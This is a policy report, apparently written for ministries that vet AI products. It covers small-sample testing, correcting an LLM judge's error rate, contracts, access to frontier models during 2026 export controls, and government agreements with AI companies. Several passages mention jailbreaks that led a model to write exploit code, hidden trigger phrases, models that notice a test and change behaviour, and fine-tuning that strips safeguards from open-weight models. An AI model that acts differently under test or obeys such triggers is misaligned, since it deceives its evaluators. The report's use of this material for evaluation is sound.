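Several researchers have tried to shrink large benchmarks without changing which models rank highest. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), a fixed set of 40 tasks ranked 24 entries in nearly the same order as the full evaluation, using only 17 percent of the runs. Kendall's tau was 0.95, meaning roughly 97 of every 100 pairs kept their order. Almost any subset of that size worked reasonably well if it drew equally on each skill. *Scales++* (2025) used only 0.25 percent of the questions behind a public leaderboard to predict full scores with an average error of 3.2 percent.

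Researchers disagree about how to choose the questions. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) recommends tasks that 30 to 70 percent of earlier attempts passed. Across eight benchmarks, this ranked systems more reliably than random sampling, whose results varied a lot from one draw to the next. But *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which random sampling remained hard to beat, particularly for systems that nobody had tested before. To decide how many questions to use, *MINCE* (2026) takes seven models' results on a full benchmark and simulates smaller tests until adding questions hardly improves the tests' accuracy.

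Agreement between small tests can also be misleading. In one case in *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026), different subsets of a benchmark ranked the models almost identically, but those rankings differed noticeably from the full benchmark's (a rank correlation of 0.82).

These methods can help a ministry use a public benchmark to shortlist products, but they are less useful for deciding whether to approve a product. For that, the ministry needs to know how often the assistant fails, but Ndzomga found that when the software around the model changes, small sets of tasks predict scores much less reliably than they predict rankings. Choosing only tasks of medium difficulty would also leave out cases with obvious danger signs, where a failure would be most alarming. Most of these methods also need earlier results from several systems, which do not exist for a new Kiswahili test. If the team can't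 run all 400 cases, it should draw a random sample from each group of patients.

### Checking the judge

The team runs the 400 referral cases and has an LLM judge grade the answers. On the first run, the judge marks 48 answers (12 percent) as wrong. In the joint tests, LLM judges often disagreed with human graders over Kiswahili, so the two clinicians grade 300 answers without seeing the judge's grades.

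They draw these answers from all three runs and take more of the difficult cases, because a purely random sample would contain few bad answers. They must not choose answers by the judge's verdict, because a sample of mostly flagged answers would leave out many of the failures the judge missed and make the judge look better than it is.

The clinicians find 40 bad answers, of which the judge had flagged 34. Its sensitivity, the share of bad answers it catches, is therefore 0.85. Of the 260 good answers, it had passed 247, so its specificity is 0.95. The team can now correct the judge's figure:

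true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.80 = 8.75 percent

Counting the answers shows why this correction works. If 35 of the 400 answers are bad, the judge catches about 30 of them and wrongly flags about 18 of the 365 good ones, for a total of 48 flagged answers. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is when the diagnostic test makes mistakes.

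The correction can also raise the rate. In the Japanese results described earlier, the judge missed about half of one model's unacceptable answers and flagged no acceptable ones, so a team using that judge would have to roughly double the observed rate.

Correcting for the judge makes the result less certain, because the team has only estimated the judge's error rates. For the clinic assistant, the 95 percent range is roughly 4 to 14 percent. If people had graded all 400 answers and found the same rate, the range would be about 6 to 11.5 percent. The corrected rate depends heavily on specificity, because there are so many good answers to flag by mistake. If specificity were 0.92, the corrected rate would be about 5 percent.

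The method assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rate on easy and difficult cases. The team also has to repeat it for each product, since a judge can be accurate on one and far too lenient on another. If sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, the judge does no better than guessing and the team should discard the judge's grades.

For a single run of 400 answers, the team may be better off without a judge. If two people each spent five minutes on every answer, they would need about 67 hours in total, only 17 more than they would spend checking the judge on 300 answers. The judge saves more time when the team repeats the test after every update.

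### Making the decision

IMDA advises organisations to set their limits before testing, so that nobody moves them to suit the result. Organisations may revise a limit afterwards if they have evidence and record the reason. If no law sets a limit, they can compare the product with human performance, similar products, an earlier version or the underlying model.

The ministry uses human performance as its standard. Before the test, 20 other nurses judge the same 400 cases on paper and get 15 percent wrong, so the ministry decides that the top of the assistant's error range must be below 15 percent. The corrected range ends at about 14 percent, so the assistant passes. It would have failed on the judge's uncorrected figure of 12 percent, because the margin of error reaches just over 15. Since the assistant passes by only about 1 point and the nurses' own score is uncertain by 3 or 4 points, the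 result supports a limited trial but not a national launch.

Some failures are too serious to be offset by good results elsewhere. IMDA calls limits on these failures "hard gates" and suggests allowing none for known cases of severe harm. Litmus, a Singapore government testing service, has 1,600 prompts and a default pass mark of 95 percent safe answers, but a single failure that could seriously mislead citizens requires investigation whatever the overall score. The clinic ministry sets a hard gate on patient records, and the assistant passes by refusing all 300 requests.

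The team then reads the bad answers. Of the 30 that the judge correctly flagged, 13 concern babies under two months old, although only 50 of the 400 cases do. The assistant gets at least 26 percent of those 50 cases wrong, which was not visible in the average. The ministry asks the supplier to make the assistant advise referral for every baby under two months, whatever the nurse types.

To help the supplier fix other failures, the team tests parts of the product separately. It may find that the assistant retrieves the wrong page of the national guidelines, or that a filter blocks ordinary words for parts of the body. The team shows the supplier only half of the cases. If the assistant improves only on those, the supplier hasn't fixed the underlying problem.

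Written cases cannot show whether nurses make better decisions with the assistant. To find out, the ministry could choose 20 clinics, draw lots to decide which ten get the assistant first, and compare referrals over six months. Twenty clinics may be too few to detect a small benefit, but supervisors would see whether nurses ignore the warnings or follow bad advice.

### What the test costs

The whole exercise uses 2,400 calls to the assistant:

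| Part of the test | Cases | Runs of each | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy first test | 40 | 5 | 200 |
| Referral decisions | 400 | 3 | 1,200 |
| Requests for patient records | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Retest of the last two sets after the supplier's fixes | 700 | 1 | 700 |
| **Total** | | | **2,400** |

At 1,500 tokens per call, including the product's built-in instructions and the answer, that comes to 3.6 million tokens. At an assumed average price of $10 per million tokens, the bill would be $36. The judge might use about as many tokens again, and a model that reasons at length before answering could use several times more. The bill would still probably be in the hundreds of dollars at most.

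People's time costs far more. At ten minutes each, the 740 cases would take about 123 hours to write and check. Two reviewers spending five minutes each on 300 answers would add 50 hours between them. The nurses who judge the cases on paper would need about 20 hours at three minutes a case. The total is nearly 200 hours, or a working week for five people, not counting planning, analysis or negotiation. Dias warns that developing and carrying out such tests can take several months.

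Tests of frontier models cost much more. The fees for closed models in Stanford's HELM came to $38,001, and agents use more tokens because they work through many steps. In the Network's hacking tests, ten attempts at each of the 119 puzzles, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, could use almost 3 billion tokens for one model. That is more than 800 times as many as the clinic test used, and would cost up to about $30,000 at the same assumed price. The actual bill would be lower because many attempts end early, but it would not include the cost of the specialists who build the test and read the records.

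### What the test cannot detect

A test of this size will usually miss rare, severe failures. IMDA says that detecting a failure rate of 0.01 percent with 99.99 percent confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts for each kind of risk. The correct figure is about 92,000, because the chance of seeing no failure in n prompts, 0.9999ⁿ, has to fall to 0.0001. With 10,000 prompts, testers would have only a 63 percent chance of seeing a single failure or more. Yet if nurses sent the assistant a million messages a year, it would fail about 100 times at that rate.

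The test also reveals little about abilities that nurses' messages do not require. The underlying model might be able to help with a cyberattack, or someone might have trained it to behave differently when its input contains a particular phrase. Checking for either takes elicitation specialists and sometimes access to the model's parameters.

According to the Network's guide, models can detect a test without mentioning it and then behave differently. Realistic test messages reduce this risk. The team can also compare the assistant's test answers with its answers in the trial clinics. If the assistant is careful in the test but careless with real nurses, the test score is unreliable.

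Finally, the results apply only to the version that the team tested.

### Contract terms and monitoring

A ministry has the most influence over a supplier before it signs the contract, so it should settle the terms then. Some terms directly address the test's weaknesses.

| Term | What the ministry could ask for | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Update notice | Thirty days' warning of any change to the model, instructions or filters, with the old version available meanwhile | The team can retest before nurses use the new version |
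| Logs | Copies of questions, answers and version numbers, with patients' names removed | The team can find failures that the test missed and compare real use with the test |
| Incident reports | A report within three days of any serious failure, including failures in other countries | The ministry hears of rare failures from a much larger number of users |
| Right to suspend | Power to stop using the product at once, without a penalty, while someone investigates | Nurses do not have to keep using a dangerous product until the contract ends |
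| Test access | A separate account for testing, identical to the product that nurses use | The team can repeat its tests without disturbing the clinics |
| Right to publish | Permission to release the results, except details that would help an attacker | Other countries can use the work, and the supplier has a reason to fix problems |

Galdon Clavell and Magaard would probably rank the last term among the most important. They argue that publication does more than regulation to turn an audit into accountability, and their own unpublished audits are a good example of what happens without publication.

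Each term has limits. A supplier that builds on another company's model may be unable to give more notice than it receives, so the contract should require it to pass on any warning immediately. Logs are useful only if someone reads them, and they give the ministry more sensitive data to protect. The right to suspend the assistant is of little use if clinics cannot work without it, so clinics should keep their paper guidelines and keep training nurses to use them.

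A country that buys a few hundred licences may not get every term. It should hold out longest for update notices and the right to suspend, neither of which should burden an honest supplier much. Without notice of updates, the ministry may not know that its test results are out of date, and if it does find out, it may be unable to act unless it has the right to suspend.

After the launch, the two clinicians could read 50 real exchanges a month, which would take each of them about four hours. IMDA recommends a small, targeted selection of the original tests for routine reviews, and the full set after a major change to the product. It also recommends adding cases when users report problems that the tests did not cover.

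Running the same 400 cases before and after an update also makes changes easier to detect. Suppose the assistant now gets 22 cases wrong that it used to get right, and 8 cases right that it used to get wrong. If the update had made no difference, about as many cases should have changed in each direction, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would happen by chance only about one time in 60. The ministry would have good reason to keep the old version while the supplier investigates.

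## Who gives access to the most advanced models and who can withdraw it

The ministry's team tested the clinic assistant through an ordinary account, so it saw what a nurse would see. The team could not find out what the underlying model would do without its safeguards, or test a new version before release. Only the developer can grant that kind of access, and in June 2026 the US government showed that it can overrule the developer.

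### What each level of access lets a tester conclude

Anyone with a public account can test a model as the company sells it. If the model refuses to explain an attack, the tester can't tell whether it lacks the ability or whether its safeguards blocked the answer.

When a model fails a test, a government may not know whether the model lacks the ability or its safeguards blocked it. The developer can settle this by switching off the filters around the model or by supplying a version it has not trained to refuse. Suppose a model solves 2 of 50 hacking tasks through the public interface and 30 of 50 with its safeguards off. The second score is the better measure of its ability, and the difference shows how much the safeguards block. A government needs both scores, because a criminal who gets around the safeguards has something close to the model without them.

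Pre-deployment access lets testers examine a model before release, while the developer can still fix what they find. The access may be a basic connection or something deeper. Testers usually have little time. The developer may also keep changing the model until release, so testers need to confirm that the public version is the one they tested.

The deepest access is to the model's parameters or the calculations it performs as it answers. Testers can then train the model further to see whether a suppressed ability returns, or search for a hidden phrase that changes its behaviour. If they hold a copy of the parameters, they can repeat a test years later on exactly the same model.

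| Access | What testers can find out | What they still don't know |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | How the product behaves for ordinary users | Whether a refusal hides an ability |
| Safeguards off | What the model can do, and how much the safeguards block | How the finished product treats users, unless they test that too |
| Before release | Faults that the developer can still fix | Whether the released version is the same |
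| Internals or parameters | Whether further training brings out dangerous abilities, and sometimes why the model fails | Whether they missed something, since these methods are immature |

Knowing how the safeguards work also helps testers target the weak points. The UK's AI Security Institute says OpenAI and Anthropic gave it "non-public tooling and safeguard details" for this purpose. But each outsider who holds such details gives attackers another person to steal them from. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, includes a matrix of access and risk in its report on outside evaluators.

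Testers with good access can still miss flaws. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the British institute, private organisations and the company's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June 2026. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks. Three days after the launch, the US government acted on a report of a narrower jailbreak.

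### How foreigners lost Fable and Mythos in June

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic sold Fable to the public with safeguards and gave Mythos, with some safeguards lifted, to a limited group of partners. On 12 June, the company received an export control directive that barred "any foreign national" from both, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* identifies the directive as a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone while its other models kept working.

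*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (The National Law Review, 2026) calls this the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model. The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws. Most of the public detail about the dispute comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial interest in making the problem look small.

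The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that Lutnick confirmed the change and wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. The company had added a filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time.

Foreign partners had to wait longer for Mythos. Anthropic announced on 1 July that access to both models was back, but The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that Mythos had returned only to a set of American organisations and that Anthropic was still working with the US government on the rest. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said some Indian agencies and firms had recently been granted access to Mythos, but did not say whether they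 could use it again. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, received Mythos 5 only in early September, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

South Korea signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic while the controls were in force. According to a Korean report on HeadTopics, the company told Seoul it would try to resolve the Mythos problem by talking to US officials. So even with the agreement, the Korean government had to wait for a decision in Washington.

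A clinic system built on Fable would have gone down for nearly three weeks. The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, which was early Saturday morning in Nairobi. A second model that the ministry had already tested on the same 400 referral cases would have helped, but a contract promising thirty days' notice would not, because the supplier had no notice to pass on.

The product also came back with new filters. When they blocked a request, Anthropic redirected the user to an older model, Opus 4.8. Test results on refusals from before 12 June were therefore out of date, and some answers attributed to "Fable" would come from Opus 4.8. The ministry could identify those answers only if its logs included version numbers.

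### The British dispute of September and October

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September. Within days, the Financial Times reported that the company had not given the British institute access before release, the first time this had happened with an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Some suspected, without confirmation, that Washington had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the Financial Times report.

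The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, officially confirmed the omission in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. The Business and Trade Committee (2026) had complained to him on 7 September that a meeting requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes de Zoete as writing that, as Anthropic had made clear, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. At that point the institute had missed one model but was still receiving others.

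Accounts of what happened next rely mainly on anonymous sources. On 24 September, two days after both companies launched new models, Politico reported that the White House had asked them to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reports that the official said the government wanted to secure American systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". That policy is hard to reconcile with the British test of Astra, unless American officials had already finished reviewing it.

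A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In public, the British government said only that the institute was still working closely with the US government and the companies. OpenAI declined to comment, and Anthropic and the White House did not immediately reply.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). Again, neither the administration nor the companies immediately commented. The next day the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed in a speech that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon". He said Britain had worked with Washington and the companies to "retain" its access (The Tribune,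 *Build machines that serve us*).

Narayan's example, Gemini, is a Google model, while the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. He did not list the other models under test, so his speech does not show whether the institute ever received Mythos 5.1. The Indian Express reports that ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. The interruption was probably longer, because the request must have come before 24 September and the institute had already gone without Mythos 5.1 since the start of the month.

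Bloomberg asked Narayan how durable the arrangement was. He said that a country reliant on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", but he was confident that testing would continue (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

### What this means for countries with less influence

The UK had more to bargain with than almost any other country. It has the best-funded institute, and the AI Safety Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* records that institute's signed agreement with its American counterpart to share access to models. UK ministers could raise the matter at the United Nations and at a gathering of AI developers hosted by the King. A low-capacity country has few of these advantages, and neither a company nor the White House loses much by turning such a country down.

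Countries with few resources are also affected when the UK loses access to advanced models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the British findings on the first Mythos model came out six days after Anthropic announced it, and that security experts cited them widely. Liz Kendall, then the technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from the British institute's work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). If British testers have to wait for an American review, those countries may get the evidence only after their own agencies have started using the model.

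If the British institute gets no access, other governments may have to depend on American reviews they cannot read, since the US centre no longer publishes its research. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had also declined to publish its AI security framework, so a foreign ministry would not know what requirements a model had to meet.

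The American position is defensible. Officials who learn that a model can break into computers have good reason to repair their own systems before they let others study it, and a ministry that buys the product a year later loses little from a short delay. The ministry's network administrators lose more, because once a company releases the model, an attacker can use it against computers in Nairobi as easily as in Washington, and only the American officials have had time to prepare.

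At the end of November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered other countries the institute's "capabilities and expertise", according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. They could gain a good deal from its methods and staff, but Britain cannot give them access to a model it has not received itself. When a new model appears without a British report, a ministry should record that it has no independent evidence about the model.

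### Voluntary access and legal power

As Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, the British institute cannot compel a company to share a model, and only new legislation could change that. The European Commission has had such a power since August 2026, when it gained authority to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office may evaluate a model to check compliance when the developer's documents do not settle the question, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole EU. The Commission can ask for access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint outside experts to do the testing. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

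This helps small members of the EU most. Malta alone could not pressure a large AI company by threatening to close its market, but the Commission acts for all 27 countries. The Act also lets a national authority that is investigating a high-risk system ask the AI Office for information about the underlying model if it cannot get it itself. Members can call on the EU's scientific panel for expert help, perhaps for a fee. But Malta cannot order an evaluation itself, and it would still have to test how a system works in Maltese and in its own hospitals.

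The EU AI Act governs models that companies place on the EU market, so the Commission probably could not have demanded access to Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic supplied it only to Americans. Britain's voluntary arrangement lets testers see a model before anyone can buy it, but only for as long as the company and its government agree.

European law also cannot cancel an American order. If Washington barred foreign access while the Commission demanded it, a company would have to break one law or leave the European market. In June, Anthropic obeyed the US directive within hours. Minval Politika reports that, in response, the Commission called security a common problem and warned against measures that discriminate against partners.

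A small country outside the EU could copy Article 92, but a company might stop selling there. The country has more influence through its purchasing terms, at least for products with several competing suppliers.

### Testing open-weight models instead

Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking permission. A university can download the parameters, switch off any filters, examine the internals and publish what it finds. The developer can't change or withdraw the downloaded copy, so the version being tested stays the same. A hospital can also run the model on its own computers, so patients' records stay on site.

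Open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models took about three months on average to match the best closed models. That estimate is more than a year old and covers only models that outsiders could measure. A restricted model such as Mythos 5.1 may be further ahead than any public comparison shows.

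The lag also depends on the task. When Anthropic disputed the June directive, it named Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company that publishes its models' parameters, among the models that could find the same software flaws as Fable. If so, the export controls kept Fable from foreigners but not that particular ability. Kimi might still not match Fable on harder attacks. A ministry can measure the lag that matters to it by running its own test on both kinds of model. On the clinic's referral cases, an open-weight model might do just as well, or it might do much worse because its developer trained it on little Kiswahili.

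A good result on an open-weight model is weak evidence that a closed one would also do well, because the developers used different training data, trained their models to refuse different things and added different filters. The pattern of errors may also differ between models. In the July 2025 joint tests, the larger model was safest in English and the smaller one in French. Finding a dangerous ability in an open-weight model is a reason to suspect that a stronger closed model has it too, but not finding it doesn't show that the closed model lacks it.

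Users can remove the safeguards of an open-weight model in several ways. A filter is separate software, so they can leave it out. Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, but further training on examples of compliance can undo this. Some developers leave dangerous material out of the original training data so that the model never learns it. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute tested this approach on open-weight models of proteins. The approach removed the intended knowledge and little else, but the effect did not necessarily last after further training.

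A ministry that uses a downloaded model in its own clinics controls that copy and can keep the safeguards on, so its tests of what the model refuses to do remain valid until the ministry changes something. But a criminal can download the same file and remove the safeguards, so the ministry should judge the danger to the public by how the model performs without any of them.

Running a large open-weight model also requires expensive processors and people to maintain them. A ministry can pay a hosting company instead, but then it depends on a supplier again. A smaller model on the ministry's own machines, tested in advance on the referral cases, could still give nurses basic advice if the main product suddenly became unavailable.

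## Agreements with AI companies and how to judge a company's governance

When a government wants more from an AI company than ordinary customers get, it usually starts by signing a memorandum of understanding (MoU). In 2026, Anthropic signed MoUs with Rwanda in February, Australia in April, South Korea in June and Singapore in October. The four agreements are similar in form but offer very different things to officials who have to vet AI systems.

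### Anthropic's four agreements

Rwanda's agreement with Anthropic is mostly about using the company's products. Anthropic lists three areas of work over three years. It will support the health ministry's plans to eliminate cervical cancer and reduce malaria and maternal deaths. Government developers will use Claude models and Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, and will receive training and credits to pay for queries. The MoU also includes an earlier education deal, which provided 2,000 Claude licences for educators and AI literacy training for public servants. Anthropic's announcement mentions no model evaluation, test results or incident reports. Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation, in *Government of Rwanda and Anthropic strengthen partnership to advance AI*, likewise describes technical support, capacity building and deployment.

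Learning to use Claude does not teach people how to test it, but the credits could probably pay for a test in Kinyarwanda similar to the clinic test, if the company lets Rwanda spend them that way. Model fees for the clinic test were a few hundred dollars at most.

The Australian Government (2026) published the signed text of its MoU with Anthropic, so anyone can check the terms. The main clause on safety provides for "technical exchanges and collaborations" with bodies such as Australia's AI Safety Institute. The clause includes no commitment to share models for testing, test results or notice of incidents. Much of the rest of the MoU concerns energy, data centres, start-ups, skills and the use of AI in the public service. The parties state that the MoU has no legal effect, gives Anthropic no preference in purchasing, grants or regulation, and commits neither side to future arrangements.

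Anthropic described the deal in stronger terms, calling a commitment to work with the Australian institute "central" to the MoU (Anthropic, 2026). *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (GovTech Review, 2026) reports that the company says it will share its findings on new capabilities and risks and take part in joint evaluations. The signed text does not spell out either promise. Anthropic may well keep both, but if it stopped, Australia could not cite a clause requiring it to continue.

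South Korea's agreement is more specific about testing. Anthropic plans to evaluate the safety of its models in Korean with the country's AI safety institute, and to exchange information on AI-enabled cyber threats with the government (Anthropic, 2026). According to the science ministry, as reported by Digital Today, the plans also include red-team evaluations of AI agents. Testing in Korean makes sense because some attacks in the February 2025 joint tests worked only in Korean.

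The month before, the ministry had asked Anthropic for information to help Korea prepare before the company disclosed software vulnerabilities, Digital Today reported. An exchange of information about threats is vaguer than that request and leaves open what Korea will be told and when.

Singapore's agreement is the broadest. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic opens office in Singapore, partners with government on AI safety*, Anthropic will hold technical talks with the country's safety bodies about model evaluation, testing standards and incident response. It also plans to share some of its research and data with the government. In the week of the signing, Anthropic and Singapore's safety institute trained government and civil society experts in evaluating models, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*. Rwanda needs such training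 much more than Singapore does, but the training announced there is in using AI.

Michael Sellitto, who heads Anthropic's Asia-Pacific policy work, confirmed at a press conference that Singapore still gets no priority access to unreleased models (Koh, 2026, *Anthropic signs MOU with Singapore on AI safety*). He also said the company would share information about incidents "as quickly as we responsibly can", which lets Anthropic decide what is responsible.

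### Agreements with other companies

The United States got a stronger promise in 2024. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* describes MoUs that gave the institute access to each company's major new models before and after release. Both companies are American, and the US government has far more ways to pressure them than Rwanda or even Australia has.

| Agreement | Models to test | Evaluation work | Incidents | Training, credits and other support |
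|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Rwanda, 2026 | None announced | None announced | None announced | Training, credits, 2,000 licences |
| Anthropic and Australia, 2026 | No clause | "Technical exchanges" | No clause | Help with skills, start-ups and research |
| Anthropic and South Korea, 2026 | None announced | Safety tests in Korean, red-teaming of agents | Exchange on cyber threats | Claude access for up to 60 researchers, offered alongside the MoU |
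| Anthropic and Singapore, 2026 | No early access | Exchanges on evaluation and testing standards | Exchanges on incident response | Evaluator training, AI skills for officials |
| Microsoft and Singapore, 2026 | To be explored | Joint test methods, including for different languages | None announced | None announced |
| OpenAI and Anthropic with the US, 2024 | Before and after release | Joint work on evaluation and reducing risks | None announced | None announced |

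Microsoft and IMDA, the Singaporean regulator, made an agreement in June 2026. The Straits Times' *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI* reports that the two will look for ways to access frontier models for testing. Microsoft offers models from OpenAI and Anthropic through its cloud service, though it is not a leading developer of frontier models itself. It can therefore help Singapore test models that customers can already use, but access before release would still depend on the developers.

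The same company may agree to cooperate on AI evaluation with one country and to invest in another. In June, OpenAI agreed with South Korea's safety institute to share knowledge of evaluation methods and benchmarks for high-risk uses, according to MLex's *South Korea's AI Safety Institute, OpenAI sign MOU on AI safety* (2026). OpenAI's memorandum of understanding with Singapore covers an applied AI laboratory, talent and wider use of AI, and comes with a commitment of more than S$300 million, according to Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI. CNA's *Anthropic opens Singapore office, signs AI safety agreement with government* (2026) reports that Singapore also has a deal with Google DeepMind.

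A single agreement sometimes covers both government use of a company's AI and safety research. A British memorandum of understanding of February 2025 was mainly about using Claude in public services, but it also continued Anthropic's research with the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Verdict's *Anthropic partners with UK government to advance AI*. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025) describes a memorandum with Anthropic that is limited to exchanging information and good practice in testing models. Because the label "AI safety partnership" could cover anything from pre-release testing to discounted software, officials need to read the clauses to learn what a new agreement includes.

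### Signs that a company is well governed

The value of an MoU without legal force depends mostly on how consistently the company keeps its commitments. A low-capacity country can judge the company by things that outsiders can check, even though it can't inspect a developer's offices in San Francisco.

| Criterion | What to check |
|---|---|
| Published risk thresholds | How dangerous a model must be before the company restricts it or holds it back, and who decides |
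| Independent oversight | Whether anyone who does not answer to the chief executive can stop a release |
| Outside evaluators | Whether they can publish bad findings without permission and say what the company removed |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Whether staff can take a concern to a regulator without losing pay or breaking a contract |
| Prompt incident disclosure | How many days passed before the company told the people affected |
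| Kept commitments | What the company did when a promise became expensive |

A lawyer and a researcher could collect most of this from company policies, evaluators' reports and the press, without running a model. The ministry would still have to run its local tests, because a well-governed developer can sell an assistant that misreads Kiswahili.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outsiders work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that these "embedded evaluators" can observe models during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff. They could notice, for example, that a team had ignored a bad test result, which someone testing only the finished model would miss.

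The first partner was Accenture, a consulting company whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly but thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a common pool, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The deal is not exclusive, and Accenture will also work with other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

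On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and other specialists published conditions for this kind of work. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the AI companies and no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls on each company to bring in several organisations and let them disclose their disagreements.

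A flat fee from Anthropic would meet the condition on payment. The condition on other business is harder for Accenture to meet, because it earns money by helping companies and governments deploy AI. An evaluator that hopes for more work from a developer has a reason to soften its criticism, even if nobody asks it to.

Anthropic announced a different arrangement in October with METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. They can publish without approval, but Anthropic can remove limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR can say so publicly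 if it thinks the company has removed too much.

Not every outside evaluator working with Anthropic has this freedom. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, summarising a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers. METR is the only organisation in the top tier. Those in the middle tier have less access but can also publish without approval. Those in the bottom tier, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. A ministry told that "independent evaluators" approved a model should ask which tier they were in, because a company that controls publication can release only the favourable reports.

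Published criticism of a company is better evidence of an evaluator's freedom than a clause that promises it, and METR has already published at least one finding that Anthropic would not have chosen. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR (2026) concluded that the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of catastrophe from models that automate AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen five passages missing from the public version and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and Anthropic had answered more than two dozen of its questions. METR published both the original and updated reviews, explained the differences, and expected Anthropic to change the report.

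A later assessment was harder for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the post, not just the limited categories announced in October.

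METR did have the right to disclose that the redactions had happened, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A foreign ministry can give METR's conclusions some weight because they come from specialists who saw the evidence, but it cannot check the reasoning behind them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-level access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the access falls short of Altman's promise. Assessors get resources selected for each evaluation's needs.

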